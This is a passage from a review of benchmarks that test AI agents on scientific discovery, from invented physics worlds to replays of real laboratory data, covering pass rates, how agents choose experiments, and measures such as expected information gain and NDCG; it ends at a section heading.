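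In the "gravity" world, the force is inversely proportional to distance, as it would be in a two-dimensional universe, so an agent that recalls Newton's inverse-square law gets it wrong. In "yukawa" the force fades exponentially beyond a short range, and in "oscillator" it alternates between attraction and repulsion. Physicists have written about most of these ideas, and the agents were probably trained on texts that describe them, but they can't determine from memory which one applies.

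To pass a world, an agent must write a Python function that predicts the paths of new test particles with a normalised error below 0.1, and an explanation that scores at least 0.9 out of 1. The normalised error is the mean squared distance between predicted and true positions, divided by the variance of the true paths. Wiemann and colleagues describe 0.1 as a 10% error, but the threshold is more lenient than that suggests. Because the distances are squared, it allows a typical miss of $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 32%, of the spread in the paths.

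Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, marks each explanation out of ten against a rubric written by people. In the yukawa world, an agent gets full marks if it recognises that the force fades exponentially, estimates the range within about a factor of two, and correctly describes the role of each particle's properties. An agent that describes a plain attractive force gets four to six marks.

### How many worlds did agents pass?

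Wiemann and colleagues gave 11 models five attempts at each world. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Average explanation score | Normalised error | Worlds passed per attempt | Worlds passed within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 22% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 5% | 9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 3% | 9% |
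| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 2% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 1% | 5% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did far better than the other models. GPT-5.5 passed about 24 of its 110 attempts, while its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.4, passed one. Claude Opus 4.7 passed only about five more than GPT-5.5, so the order of the top two is much less certain. Both ran at their default reasoning settings and might have done better with more reasoning.

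Yu and colleagues ran the benchmark again in November 2026. Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 6% of worlds per attempt with ReAct and 15% with EpiCompass. Within three attempts, it passed 18% with ReAct and 36% with EpiCompass. These percentages would fit a test of 11 worlds with three attempts at each, where 36% would be four worlds. The result suggests that a better scaffold helps, but it doesn't show how far the strongest models have advanced since May.

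### Hidden particles and extra dimensions

The leading models failed most consistently when a world contained something they couldn't observe directly. In the "three species" world, 30 fixed particles belong to three kinds, with strengths of +1, +3 and −2, and the agent doesn't know which particle is which. In all ten runs, five each by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the model's final law gave every particle the same strength. Neither model released a probe close to an isolated particle, which would have measured that particle's strength directly.

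The "dark matter" world has 20 visible background particles and 10 invisible ones. Neither model proposed unseen particles in any run. Claude Opus 4.7 made the visible particles stronger to account for the extra pull, and GPT-5.5 invented a force that drew everything towards the centre. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration near the particles that was 6.7 times what its theory predicted, and attributed the difference to noise and chaotic motion.

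In the "extra dimensions" world, the force follows one power law at short distances and another at long distances. An agent that measures in only one range will find a simple law that fits well there but is wrong elsewhere. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b described a single inverse-square force and added a drag that did not exist.

Some runs found the right law but still failed at prediction. In the "coulomb" world, where the force follows the familiar inverse-square law, four of GPT-5.5's five runs identified the law. They failed because one test particle travelled straight through the centre, where the force becomes infinite and their code could not handle the calculation. Wiemann and colleagues attributed eight of GPT-5.5's 20 prediction failures on the public worlds to problems of this kind. Claude Opus 4.7 classified the failures, including its own, so the exact counts are somewhat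 uncertain.

### Chosen and random experiments

An agent can fail because it chose uninformative experiments or because it misread good data. To separate these causes, Wiemann and colleagues ran a version in which the computer placed the particles at random. The agent saw the resulting paths and proposed laws as usual. Any difference in results between the two versions should come from the agent's choice of experiments.

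Both leading models did better with experiments they had chosen. Claude Opus 4.7 kept improving as its budget rose from 2 rounds to 16. GPT-5.5 was ahead with 2, 4 and 8 rounds, but its pass rate and explanations hardly improved after the fourth round. The open-weight models did about as well whoever chose the experiments. The leading agents therefore choose better than chance, but showing how close they come to the best choice would require a measure such as expected information gain.

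Two runs of Claude Opus 4.7 in the oscillator world show how much the choice of measurement times can matter. In both, the agent started with a broad sweep of positions and times. In one run, it noticed that the particles' velocities went up and down, then measured over much longer periods and found the reversing force by the fourth round. In the other, it settled on a steady 1/r force after the first round and then measured at shorter and shorter times, which were too short to reveal the reversal. It submitted the wrong law in round five, with 11 rounds unused.

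### How much does noise matter?

Wiemann and colleagues also added heavier noise to two worlds. In the two-particle yukawa world, explanation scores collapsed once the noise exceeded 20%. In the 26-particle ether world, Claude Opus 4.7 still explained the physics well at 50% noise. In one of these runs, it noticed that two identical experiments had given very different positions, considered whether noise or chaos was the cause, and planned long measurements with many repeats to average out the errors.

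The NewtonBench results look much worse. Zheng and colleagues found that a noise level of just 0.0001 cut GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 13–15%, and more noise cut it further. GPT-5-mini is a much weaker model, but the scoring is probably part of the reason too. NewtonBench gives credit only for a formula of exactly the right form, and several forms can fit slightly noisy data almost equally well. GPT-5-mini's formulas still made fairly accurate numerical predictions as the noise increased.

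### Good predictions, poor explanations

GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error of the 11 models, but Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest explanation score. Wiemann and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust its constants instead of reconsidering the idea behind it. The gap in explanation scores, 0.61 to 0.59, is too small to support this alone. Comparing prediction results with overall passes gives stronger evidence. GPT-5.5 met the prediction condition in 64% of its runs on the 11 public worlds, compared with 45% for Claude Opus 4.7, but Claude Opus 4.7 passed more often across all 22 worlds when explanations also counted.

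Other results are consistent with this. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, EpiCompass cut the normalised error on DiscoverPhysics from 0.121 to 0.012, but the average explanation score fell from 0.54 to 0.51. In NewtonBench, giving the stronger models a tool for running code slightly lowered their scores. One of these models used the tool mostly to fit functions to data. Zheng and colleagues suspect that such models stop exploring once they have a formula that fits well enough, but note that their evidence is only a correlation.

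But a low explanation score doesn't always mean poor understanding. In the "fractional" world, Qwen3.5-397B submitted an inverse-square law with a constant of about 0.16. The law predicted the test paths almost perfectly, but the judge gave the explanation five out of ten because it left out the fractional Laplacian, the unusual mathematical operator from which the force derives. If the fraction is one half, the force in two dimensions is exactly inverse-square, with a constant of 1/(2π), or about 0.159. So the agent had probably found the right law, and lost marks for describing it in simpler terms than those in the rubric.

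### The same experiment with a real and an altered law

DiscoverPhysics has no ordinary version of each world for comparison, so it can't show how much an agent's expectations helped or hurt. SciGame, released in October 2026, allows this comparison by pairing every real law with an altered one. The agent has the same equipment and range of settings in both, and only the readings differ. In the altered version of the pendulum task, for example, the period depends on the mass of the bob.

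Zhao and colleagues supplemented the 20 classic laws with 24 relations from 23 papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, dates chosen to fall after the models' training data ends. Each agent worked under three conditions: with no data, with a fixed set of observations (four in the main test), or with experiments of its own choosing. The simulator adds no noise. An attempt meets the weak standard if all its predictions on hidden inputs are within a set tolerance, and the strict standard if the formula is also exactly right.

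The table gives GPT-6 Astra's results when it had to find the formula without candidates to choose from. Each cell lists the result under the weak standard first, then under the strict one.

| | No data | Four preset observations | Its own experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic law, real | 57%, 37% | 100%, 67% | 100%, 63% |
| Classic law, altered | 0%, 0% | 20%, 0% | 95%, 2% |
| Recent relation, real | 24%, 0% | 90%, 21% | 100%, 19% |
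| Recent relation, altered | 0%, 0% | 42%, 10% | 99%, 17% |

The 95% and 99% results are the best evidence so far that an agent can work out how a system behaves when it can't have memorised the system's law. The agent started with no data and chose its own experiments, and its formulas remained accurate on inputs it had never tried. But the simulated world had no noise and the agent knew which variables it could control, so the setting was much easier than DiscoverPhysics.

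The low strict scores probably reflect the difficulty of the formulas at least as much as the influence of memorised laws. Zhao and colleagues conclude that familiar laws interfere with learning altered ones, and GPT-6 Astra recovered the exact altered formula of a classic law in only one of 60 attempts. But its success rate at recovering exact forms was only slightly higher for real relations from recent papers (19%) than for altered ones (17%). The altered classic laws are also complicated. The pendulum formula, for example, appears to combine a dependence on mass, an additional exponent of 1.2 and an interaction between mass and length. Strong models often fitted a polynomial instead, which can predict well without having the right form.

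SciGame also complicates the finding that agents benefit from choosing their own experiments. GPT-6 Astra did far better on altered laws when it could choose, but it could also make unlimited observations, and one run made 485. With eight observations of the altered recent relations, it met the weak standard in 65% of attempts when the observations were preset and in 31% when it chose them. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent, which had no reason to plan for only eight observations because it had no such limit. GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model, did worse when choosing even without a limit, and its success rate on the same relations fell from 31% with four preset observations to 6% with its own experiments.

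### Should an agent ignore what it knows?

One objection to all these benchmarks is that invented laws reward an agent for ignoring sound background knowledge. Suppose a student finds that a pendulum's period depends on its mass. If, for illustration, one set-up in a hundred has a fault that would produce this reading, and the chance that the textbooks are wrong is one in a million, then a fault is 10,000 times as likely as a new law. The student should check the apparatus. In SciGame, half the tasks have an altered law and no instrument is faulty, so the sensible response to the same reading is to reject the textbook law.

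Agents may even learn to expect altered laws. In another version of the SciGame tasks, the agent receives both the real and the altered formula and has to decide which one applies. Without any data, GPT-6 Astra met the weak standard in 98% of attempts when the real classic law applied and in none when the altered one did, so it defaulted to the known law, as a scientist would. GPT-5.5 scored 73% and 32%, and seems to have chosen the altered formula in about a third of its attempts. Its instructions included a warning that the world might not follow familiar laws.

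Including ordinary physics in the test partly addresses this problem, because an agent that always distrusts the textbook will then lose marks. SciGame does this with its pairs. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) describes 15 simulated rooms. The first obeys normal physics, and each of the others changes one law. Given four observations, GPT-6 Astra chose correctly between the two formulas for the classic laws in every attempt, whether the real or the altered law applied. It used its prior knowledge only when it had no better evidence, and dropped it when the data contradicted it.

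Background knowledge can also help in an invented world. An agent is more likely to recognise a force that fades exponentially if it has read about one. When GPT-5.5 failed in DiscoverPhysics, it was most often because it never considered the right kind of law. Knowing more physics, or using what it knew more readily, might have solved this problem.

The objection still holds for one important skill, which is telling a discovery from a broken instrument when the textbook is almost certainly right. Most scientists are in that situation when they get a surprising result. None of these tests shows whether an agent has this skill, because a reading that contradicts a known law is either exact or subject to simple random error, and the agent has been told to expect strange laws.

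## Do agents choose informative experiments?

In DiscoverPhysics, the two leading models did better with experiments they had chosen than with random ones. But random choice is easy to beat, and to find out how close an agent comes to the best choice, researchers need a way to measure how much information an experiment can provide.

### Expected information gain

Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, traces the usual measure to work by the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956. An experimenter starts with several hypotheses and a probability p(h) for each. The experimenter's uncertainty is the entropy H, measured in bits:

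$$H=-\sum_h p(h)\log_2 p(h)$$

Two equally likely hypotheses amount to one bit of uncertainty, and certainty amounts to zero. The expected information gain (EIG) of an experiment x is the expected drop in entropy:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x)=H\big[p(h)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[H\big[p(h\mid x,y)\big]\Big]$$

Here y is the experiment's result, and the second term is the average uncertainty that remains, weighted by how likely each result is.

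Suppose a reaction slows down sooner than a chemist expected. The catalyst may be losing activity, the product may be blocking the catalyst, or the starting material may be running out. If these explanations are equally likely, the chemist's uncertainty is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The table compares three experiments, assuming there is no noise.

| Experiment | If the catalyst is dying | If the product is blocking it | If the material is running out | Expected gain |
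|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add fresh starting material after the slowdown | No recovery | Partial recovery | Full recovery | 1.58 bits |
| Start a new run with some product already in the flask | Normal start | Slow start | Normal start | 0.92 bits |
| Repeat the original run | Same slowdown | Same slowdown | Same slowdown | 0 bits |

Adding fresh material identifies the correct hypothesis whatever the result. Starting with some product in the flask does so only if the run starts slowly, which has a one in three chance. Otherwise two hypotheses remain, leaving one bit of uncertainty. The expected remaining uncertainty is therefore 2/3 of a bit, down from the initial 1.585 bits, so the expected gain is 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits.

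The measure covers only the hypotheses on the list. If the real cause is a faulty heater, even the best experiment in the table can only lead the chemist to one of three wrong answers.

### BoxingGym

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses expected information gain to score agents in ten simulated environments. Five come from biology and medicine: the growth of dugongs, a population of peregrine falcons, predators and prey, the spread of an infection, and survival after a mastectomy. In another four, the agent studies simulated people to learn how someone weighs money now against money later, which questions students answer correctly, what emotions people attribute to a gambler, and whom they think a driverless car should save. In the tenth, the agent searches for hidden sources of a signal.

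Each environment is a probability model, so a computer can estimate how informative any experiment would be. For each experiment an agent chose, Gandhi and colleagues compared its expected information gain with the highest among 100 random experiments. They call the shortfall "regret". The best of 100 random experiments may not be the best possible one, so low regret doesn't prove that a choice was optimal.

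BoxingGym scores an agent's theory by how well it helps a second language model predict new results. After ten experiments, the agent writes a short explanation for this "novice", which has seen none of the data. This avoids a problem in DiscoverPhysics, where an agent could lose marks for describing the right law in different terms from the rubric. But a good theory can still score poorly if the novice is weak.

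GPT-4o had the lowest regret of the six models and also predicted well in several environments. But Qwen2.5-32B made good predictions in some environments despite choosing less informative experiments. Models often did better without background information about what they were studying. Agents that had this information sometimes assumed too much, such as that a signal fades equally in all directions, and kept the assumption after further experiments. The novices made worse predictions than the agents that had run the experiments.

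The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### How good are newer models?

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) tested ten models, including some from 2026, on a task that isolates the choice of experiments. An agent has five rounds to find out which of 20 known mechanisms drives a catalytic reaction. In each round, it sets the starting concentrations and receives noisy measurements at six points in time. Software then fits all 20 mechanisms to the data and reports how well each one fits. The agent only has to decide what to run next, without thinking of the hypotheses or doing the statistics.

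Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ten, identified the mechanism more often than two standard methods did. One spreads its experiments evenly over the possible conditions, and the other, Bayesian optimisation, picks each experiment using a statistical model of the earlier results. A program that approximated expected information gain did better than Gemini. Before each round, it simulated all 20 mechanisms under many possible conditions and picked the condition with the largest expected drop in entropy. The agents had no simulator, so the comparison shows how much the calculation helps rather than how badly the agents reasoned.

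*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures a similar gap. Its best procedures ask a language model for the probability of each conclusion, then calculate which experiment has the highest expected information gain. They gained about 2.5 times as much information as the best frontier model that chose its own experiments, although the two approaches tied on one dataset. A language model's probability estimates can therefore support better choices than models tend to make when asked to pick an experiment directly.

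### Building the choice into the scaffold

If a calculation chooses experiments better than models do, a scaffold can use the calculation to choose them. *LLM-AutoSciLab* describes a scaffold that has a small language model propose many hypotheses and then sorts them into families. A larger model uses these families to name a leading hypothesis, several alternatives and the conditions worth exploring. The scaffold then runs the experiment on which the hypotheses' predictions differ most, refits them all to the new data and repeats. Once one hypothesis holds up when refitted to random resamples of the data, the scaffold switches to experiments that determine its constants.

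Disagreement between hypotheses is a rough substitute for expected information gain. It is much easier to calculate, but using it can waste an experiment on separating two hypotheses that are both unlikely.

The table shows how often each method found the exact form of the hidden law or network. The enzyme and gene tasks are new. In the enzyme tasks, the agent can vary seven conditions, such as temperature and acidity, and has to find out which matter.

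| | Altered physics laws (NewtonBench) | Enzyme reactions | Gene networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AutoSciLab | 67.6% | 35.1% | 31.1% |
| Best earlier method | 24.5% (Bayesian optimisation) | 31.6% (Bayesian experimental design) | 6.7% (GIES, a causal-discovery algorithm) |
| The language model alone | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |

The scaffold also needed fewer experiments. By the paper's estimate, the strongest rivals that chose their own experiments needed two to five times as many to match it. When the researchers removed the disagreement rule, its results fell substantially on all three benchmarks, so the choice of experiments accounts for part of the gain.

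The enzyme result is weaker than it looks. Judging by the reported percentages, LLM-AutoSciLab was scored on 57 tasks but the earlier methods on only 38, including perhaps three of the 21 hard ones. On the easy and medium tasks, the counts work out at about 11 of 36 for LLM-AutoSciLab and 12 of 35 for Bayesian experimental design, practically a tie. All the main results also come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, in simulators without noise. A stronger model might gain less from the scaffold because it would choose better experiments on its own.

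Murphy's Model Discovery Agent goes further, using the language model only to propose equations. Ordinary statistical methods estimate how probable each equation is given the data, and an optimiser finds the experiment for which the more probable equations give the most different predictions. On the enzyme tasks, the agent predicted new results more accurately than LLM-AutoSciLab after the same number of experiments.

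In one of Murphy's examples, LLM-AutoSciLab ran 15 experiments on a reaction that speeds up with temperature. It then proposed a law that multiplies the temperature to the power of 25.8 by a constant of about 10⁻⁶⁹. This is a poor hypothesis because it isn't a plausible chemical mechanism. But LLM-AutoSciLab had the more accurate law on another reaction, so neither method is always better.

### A greenhouse year that can't be undone

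All these environments return results immediately. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) simulates a greenhouse in which one experiment, growing a crop, takes 180 days. An agent manages four compartments for 365 days, so each compartment has time for only two full crops. Before planting each crop, the agent sets the day and night temperatures, the carbon dioxide level, the hours of extra light and two vent controls, and it can't change these settings afterwards. It can stop a crop early, but then it loses the harvest.

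The agent isn't told the site's crop variety, building characteristics or prices, and has to learn what works from its own crops. At the end of the year it recommends one set of settings. Its score is the profit per square metre that these settings would earn in three years of weather it has not encountered.

Ding and Feng preregistered the study, fixing the models, prompts, sample size and statistical tests before the main run. They also decided in advance that a difference of less than €2 per square metre would be too small to matter. They then tested three low-cost models on 48 new sites and compared them with a Bayesian optimisation baseline.

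Bayesian optimisation is a standard way to find a good setting in few trials. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For any untried setting, the model gives a prediction and its uncertainty, and a formula uses these to pick the next trial. Ding and Feng use expected improvement, the average amount by which a trial would beat the best result so far, counting any worse result as zero.

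Suppose the best profit so far is €30. A setting that is certain to earn €31 has an expected improvement of €1. A setting with equal chances of earning €24 or €34 has an expected improvement of 0.5 × €4 = €2. The method therefore tries the risky setting, although its average profit is only €29. This differs from choosing the most informative experiment, because the goal is to find a setting that works, with or without an explanation of why it does.

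The baseline also has help that the language models lack. It starts from a standard grower's setting, searches only near the best setting it has found, and uses a statistical model tuned on 788 simulated crops from other sites. Ding and Feng first planned to use plain Bayesian optimisation. In a pilot, it scored €7.30 below the standard setting, which requires no experiments, so they replaced it.

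The table gives average scores in euros per square metre. Each method ran with and without access to sensor readings while the crops grew.

| | Starting point | After a year with sensor readings | After a year with final totals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian-optimisation baseline | 29.34 (standard setting) | 33.62 | 34.34 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 29.62 | 30.38 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 28.90 | 29.24 |
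| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.02 | 28.31 |

After a year of experiments, the language models ended close to the standard setting and €3.99 to €5.60 below the baseline. Part of the gap comes from their worse starting points, but the baseline also improved more, by €4.28 compared with €1.27 to €2.65 for the models.

The models' planting schedules are a more likely weakness than their reading of the final data. When Ding and Feng gave the records of finished campaigns to other methods, those methods didn't make significantly better recommendations. In at least 94% of the campaigns with sensor readings, the models waited for the first crops to finish before planting any more, so nothing they saw during the season could affect the next experiment. The baseline planted two of its compartments in mid-season, but it didn't benefit from the sensor readings either, so better timing alone might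 not have closed the gap.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Ding and Feng found a programming error after the first part of the run, and correcting it made the baseline stronger. In the original results, the gaps were only €1.43 to €3.09. When they assumed more heat escapes through the side walls, the gap shrank again, and MiMo finished level with the baseline.

The study didn't test any of the strongest models, so it doesn't show what they can do. Each campaign cost between 5 and 8 cents. DeepSeek ran with its reasoning switched off, and GLM could use at most 1,024 tokens to reason before each reply. A stronger model might have learned a good grower's setting in training, which would remove much of the baseline's head start. It might also stagger its crops. Ding and Feng suggest giving the agents the same starting point as the baseline, which would show how much of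 the gap comes from the search itself.

Invented sites at least make it hard for a model to remember the best settings. Standard tests of optimisation methods use well-known mathematical functions. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) found that even when the researchers had shifted these functions, agents seemed to recognise some of them partway through a run and then used what they remembered.

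### Do results change what agents do next?

An experiment is useful only if the agent responds to the result. Ding and Feng cite a 2025 study by Gupta, Hartford and Liu, who found that language models designing genetic and molecular experiments were insensitive to feedback.

Agents can also respond badly to noise. When measurements are unreliable, a high reading may come from a good candidate or from chance, so the agent must decide whether to repeat the test or try something new. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a fixed budget of noisy measurements. Three used most of it on repeat tests. On an artificial set of candidates, a fourth relied too heavily on single readings, and all five made a worse final choice than a simple scripted strategy did. The models that repeated too much seemed to have trouble coming up with new candidates. When given a list of untried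 ones, they repeated less, and two of them chose much better on real protein data.

*ChemWorld* offers a cleaner way to test how agents respond to results. Researchers can build two chemical worlds that differ only in one hidden law, with the same task, instruments and starting information. If an agent chooses different experiments in the two worlds, the reason must be the results it saw or the model's own randomness. *ChemWorld* checks six such pairs with fixed sequences of actions but does not yet compare agents.

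### When the data point the wrong way

More data doesn't help if the sample is biased. In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent designs drones to survive their missions by dividing protection among seven parts, such as the engine, wings and antenna. The agent can examine damage only on the drones that return, which creates selection bias.

In the "antenna trap" scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone. Bad weather sometimes breaks the antenna, which makes the drone safer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 of 100 drones with working antennas survive, and 80 of 100 with broken ones. Protecting the antenna would then make drones less likely to survive. But two-thirds of the 120 survivors the agent sees have broken antennas, so the antenna looks like a weak part that needs more protection.

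Another set of scenarios contains a hidden confounder, an unseen cause of two things that makes them look connected. Electromagnetic interference affects both how high drones fly and how often they fail. Altitude therefore predicts survival without causing it, and an agent that designs its drones for a different altitude has missed the interference that causes the failures.

The agent can avoid both traps by running experiments. It can send out up to 200 drones in at most ten batches, and it learns how many drones in each batch survive. If it changes only the antenna's protection from one batch to the next, it can see the effect on survival directly. It then submits a final design, which the simulator tests on 1,000 drones.

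Chen and colleagues tested 30 models on 14 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an average survival rate of 68.0%, compared with 49.0% for the unchanged original design and 78% to 85% for the best possible designs. Removing the selection bias raised the agents' average from 63.8% to 72.5%.

Some agents found the right design and then abandoned it. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 lowered the antenna's protection to the correct level and saw 70% of its drones survive, but raised the protection again before submitting. Small samples may explain part of this. If an agent divides its 200 drones equally among ten batches, each batch has 20. At a true survival rate of 70%, the rate measured in one batch has a standard error of about 10 points, so a good design can easily look worse than a bad one.

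### Finding causes by intervening

When A and B rise and fall together, the correlation alone often can't show whether A causes B or B causes A. Setting A to a chosen value can tell these apart, because B will then change only if A affects it. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) tests whether agents can use such interventions to correctly map the causes among four to seven variables.

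Each map's score is its F1, which combines the share of submitted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the agent found. A classical algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions scored 42.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%. Random maps scored 23.6%, so GPT-5.4 did no better than chance. The classical algorithm left out uncertain arrows, and 67% of the arrows it drew were correct, compared with about 35% for the two models.

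Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36.1% when it could only observe, slightly more than when it could also experiment. With 48 test worlds, the difference may be chance, but there is no sign that experimenting improved the model's answers. The models also had to read raw numbers in a prompt and couldn't run code, so the test measures arithmetic as well as experimental judgement.

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the strongest models of autumn 2026 on a more practical problem and let them write code. The output of a simulated production system, such as a bioreactor, has dropped. The agent has 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a fix. It can adjust about 25 controls. Their names are realistic but their effects are random, so knowledge of real bioreactors is little help.

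To pass, an agent has to recommend a fix that achieves at least 90% of the possible improvement and give a mostly correct account of the causes. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. The models failed at different stages. Claude Opus 5.5 tested a relevant control in isolation in only 59% of its runs. The two GPT-6 models did so in more than 90%, but they tried a working fix in only about half of their runs, because they often missed the right dose or a second control that the fix needed. Once an agent had tried a working fix, it recommended it 95% of the time, so the difficulty was in finding the right experiment.

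A short script found a working fix in about 51% of worlds, almost as many as the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, at 53%. The script measured everything once, ranked the controls by how strongly they correlated with the output, and tested them in that order. It had the advantage of keeping all its data, while the agents saw only their latest result and their own notes unless they wrote code to look up earlier data. When GPT-6 Astra could see the full history, its pass rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%, which may put it ahead of the script.

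Neither the agents nor the script could handle worlds with two independent causes. No model fixed more than 6% of these worlds, and the agents rarely recommended remedies for both causes.

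## What changes when the readings come from real laboratories?

In most of the environments described so far, the builders chose which answers were good. In replays and twins, the properties of real materials determine this, but these environments also limit which experiments an agent can run.

### How replays and twins answer a request

In 2018, chemists published the results of Pfizer's screen of 5,760 tiny reactions, which joined pairs of molecules under different conditions. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) replays these results. The agent picks a pair of molecules, a ligand (a molecule that tunes the catalyst), a base and a solvent, and the program looks up the recorded yield. The program has no yields for solvents that the chemists did not use. It also doesn't let the agent measure the same combination twice, so the agent can't repeat a reaction to find out how noisy the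 yields are. The agent therefore never has to choose between repeating a test and trying something new, a choice that Karim and Keon found models often make badly.

Some environments fill the gaps between recorded points. Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, built 37 virtual instruments, nearly all of which interpolate between recorded physics measurements. If a sample's resistance has a narrow spike between two recorded temperatures, the interpolation misses it. When Cai and colleagues compared the instruments with the original data, most matched exactly, but interpolation passes through the recorded points by construction, so the match is little evidence of accuracy between them. The instruments also leave out drift (a slow change in readings over time) and hysteresis (where a reading depends on the sample's history).

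A twin can use a fitted model instead of the lookup. Another of Wen and Liu's tests concerns copper alloys that convert carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics. The original laboratory measured 300 catalysts and trained a model on the results. The twin uses the model's predictions as its readings for 980 alloys. Those predictions also serve as the hidden truth, so if the model is wrong about an alloy, an agent that correctly predicts the alloy's real behaviour loses marks.

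### Six campaigns on published data

Autonomous Science Bench, released in October 2026, has six campaigns, two each in biology, chemistry and materials science. Five are replays, and the sixth, the propylene campaign, is a twin. In each round, the agent orders a fixed number of designs, sees the measurements and chooses the next batch.

In the nuclease campaign, for example, the agent looks for better versions of an enzyme that breaks down the DNA holding bacterial films together. The agent starts with the activity of 2,088 versions that differ from the natural enzyme by one change, then orders four batches of 96 versions with several changes each. Its 384 measurements cover 1.9% of the 20,000 versions available.

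| Campaign | What the agent looks for | Measurements | Designs on offer | Good designs it must find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclease | More active versions of a DNA-cutting enzyme | 4 × 96 | 20,000 | 190, from at least 175 families |
| Biosensor | Proteins that respond to lead but not to zinc | 3 × 10 | 677 | 21 |
| Propylene | Copper alloys that make propylene | 3 × 20 | 736 | 7 |
| Suzuki | The best conditions for joining each pair of molecules | 4 × 48 | 2,764 | 32 |
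| Oxygen evolution | Metal oxides that release oxygen from water at low voltage | 4 × 48 | 3,419 | 55, counting at most 28 per library |
| Coercivity | Iron–cobalt–nickel alloys that resist demagnetisation | 4 × 16 | 604 | At least 5 in each of two separate regions, and 12 to 14 in all |

The last column describes the discovery gate, the first of two tests an agent has to pass. It counts the good designs the agent measured. Several campaigns add a condition so that an agent can't pass by finding one good design and ordering its close relatives. In the nuclease campaign, versions linked by three changes or fewer belong to the same family.

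The second test, the learning gate, measures whether the agent can predict results it has not seen. After the last round, the agent writes a short program that scores any design. The checking software runs this program on designs the agent could never order (5,000 in the nuclease campaign) and compares the ranking with the true results.

### Scoring a ranking

The comparison uses normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure that comes from research on search engines. A user of a search engine cares most about the first few results, and a scientist with a small budget cares most about the designs at the top of the list. NDCG therefore adds up the value of the top k designs, counts each one for less the further down it appears, and divides the total by what a perfect ranking would earn:

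$$\mathrm{NDCG@}k=\frac{1}{Z_k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\max(y_i-\tau,\,0)}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true score of the design ranked i-th, and a design scoring below the baseline τ adds nothing to the sum. $Z_k$ is the value of the sum for a perfect ranking, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose only two of the unseen designs beat the baseline, one by 3 points and one by 2. An agent's program ranks the second-best design first, a worthless one next and the best one third. The sum is 2/1 + 0/1.585 + 3/2 = 3.5. A perfect ranking would give 3/1 + 2/1.585 = 4.26, so NDCG@3 is 0.82. If the program swapped the two good designs, it would score 0.94.

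The required NDCG ranges from 0.37 in the Suzuki campaign to 0.70 in the biosensor campaign. These figures are hard to compare because some rankings are easier to get right by luck. Assigning random scores gives an NDCG of 0.129 in the nuclease campaign, where the threshold is 0.42. Wen and Liu set each threshold so that a reference program they wrote would pass and simple strategies that ignore the measurements would nearly always fail.

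NDCG scores only the order of a ranking, so an agent can pass the learning gate with a purely statistical fit, without understanding why one enzyme works better than another. "Learning" is therefore a weaker standard here than in DiscoverPhysics, where agents also had to explain the law.

### What did agents achieve?

Wen and Liu ran ten models, each in a general-purpose coding scaffold, three times on every campaign. Of the 180 attempts, 51 passed both gates. GPT-6 Astra passed 72% of its attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67%, a difference of one attempt in 18. GPT-5.6 Terra passed 44%, Muse Wonder 39% and GPT-5.6 Luna 28%. None of the other five passed more than 11%.

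The stronger models were also far more expensive. GPT-6 Astra's 18 attempts cost $190, or about $14.60 per success, while GPT-5.6 Luna's cost $7, or about $1.40 per success.

All 180 attempts used every round and delivered a working program, so no agent failed by stopping early. The table shows which gates the agents missed.

| Campaign | Passed | Missed discovery only | Missed learning only | Missed both |
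|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclease | 8 | 5 | 0 | 17 |
| Biosensor | 7 | 14 | 0 | 9 |
| Propylene | 6 | 1 | 19 | 4 |
| Suzuki | 12 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Oxygen evolution | 13 | 0 | 13 | 4 |
| Coercivity | 5 | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| All | 51 | 29 | 34 | 66 |

Nearly half of the 129 failed attempts passed one of the two gates. The coercivity campaign was the hardest, and in nine of its 30 attempts the agent never reached the second region of good alloys. The data come from a paper that points towards cobalt–nickel alloys, and an agent that follows this advice finds only one of the two regions.

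### Why good finds can make a poor model

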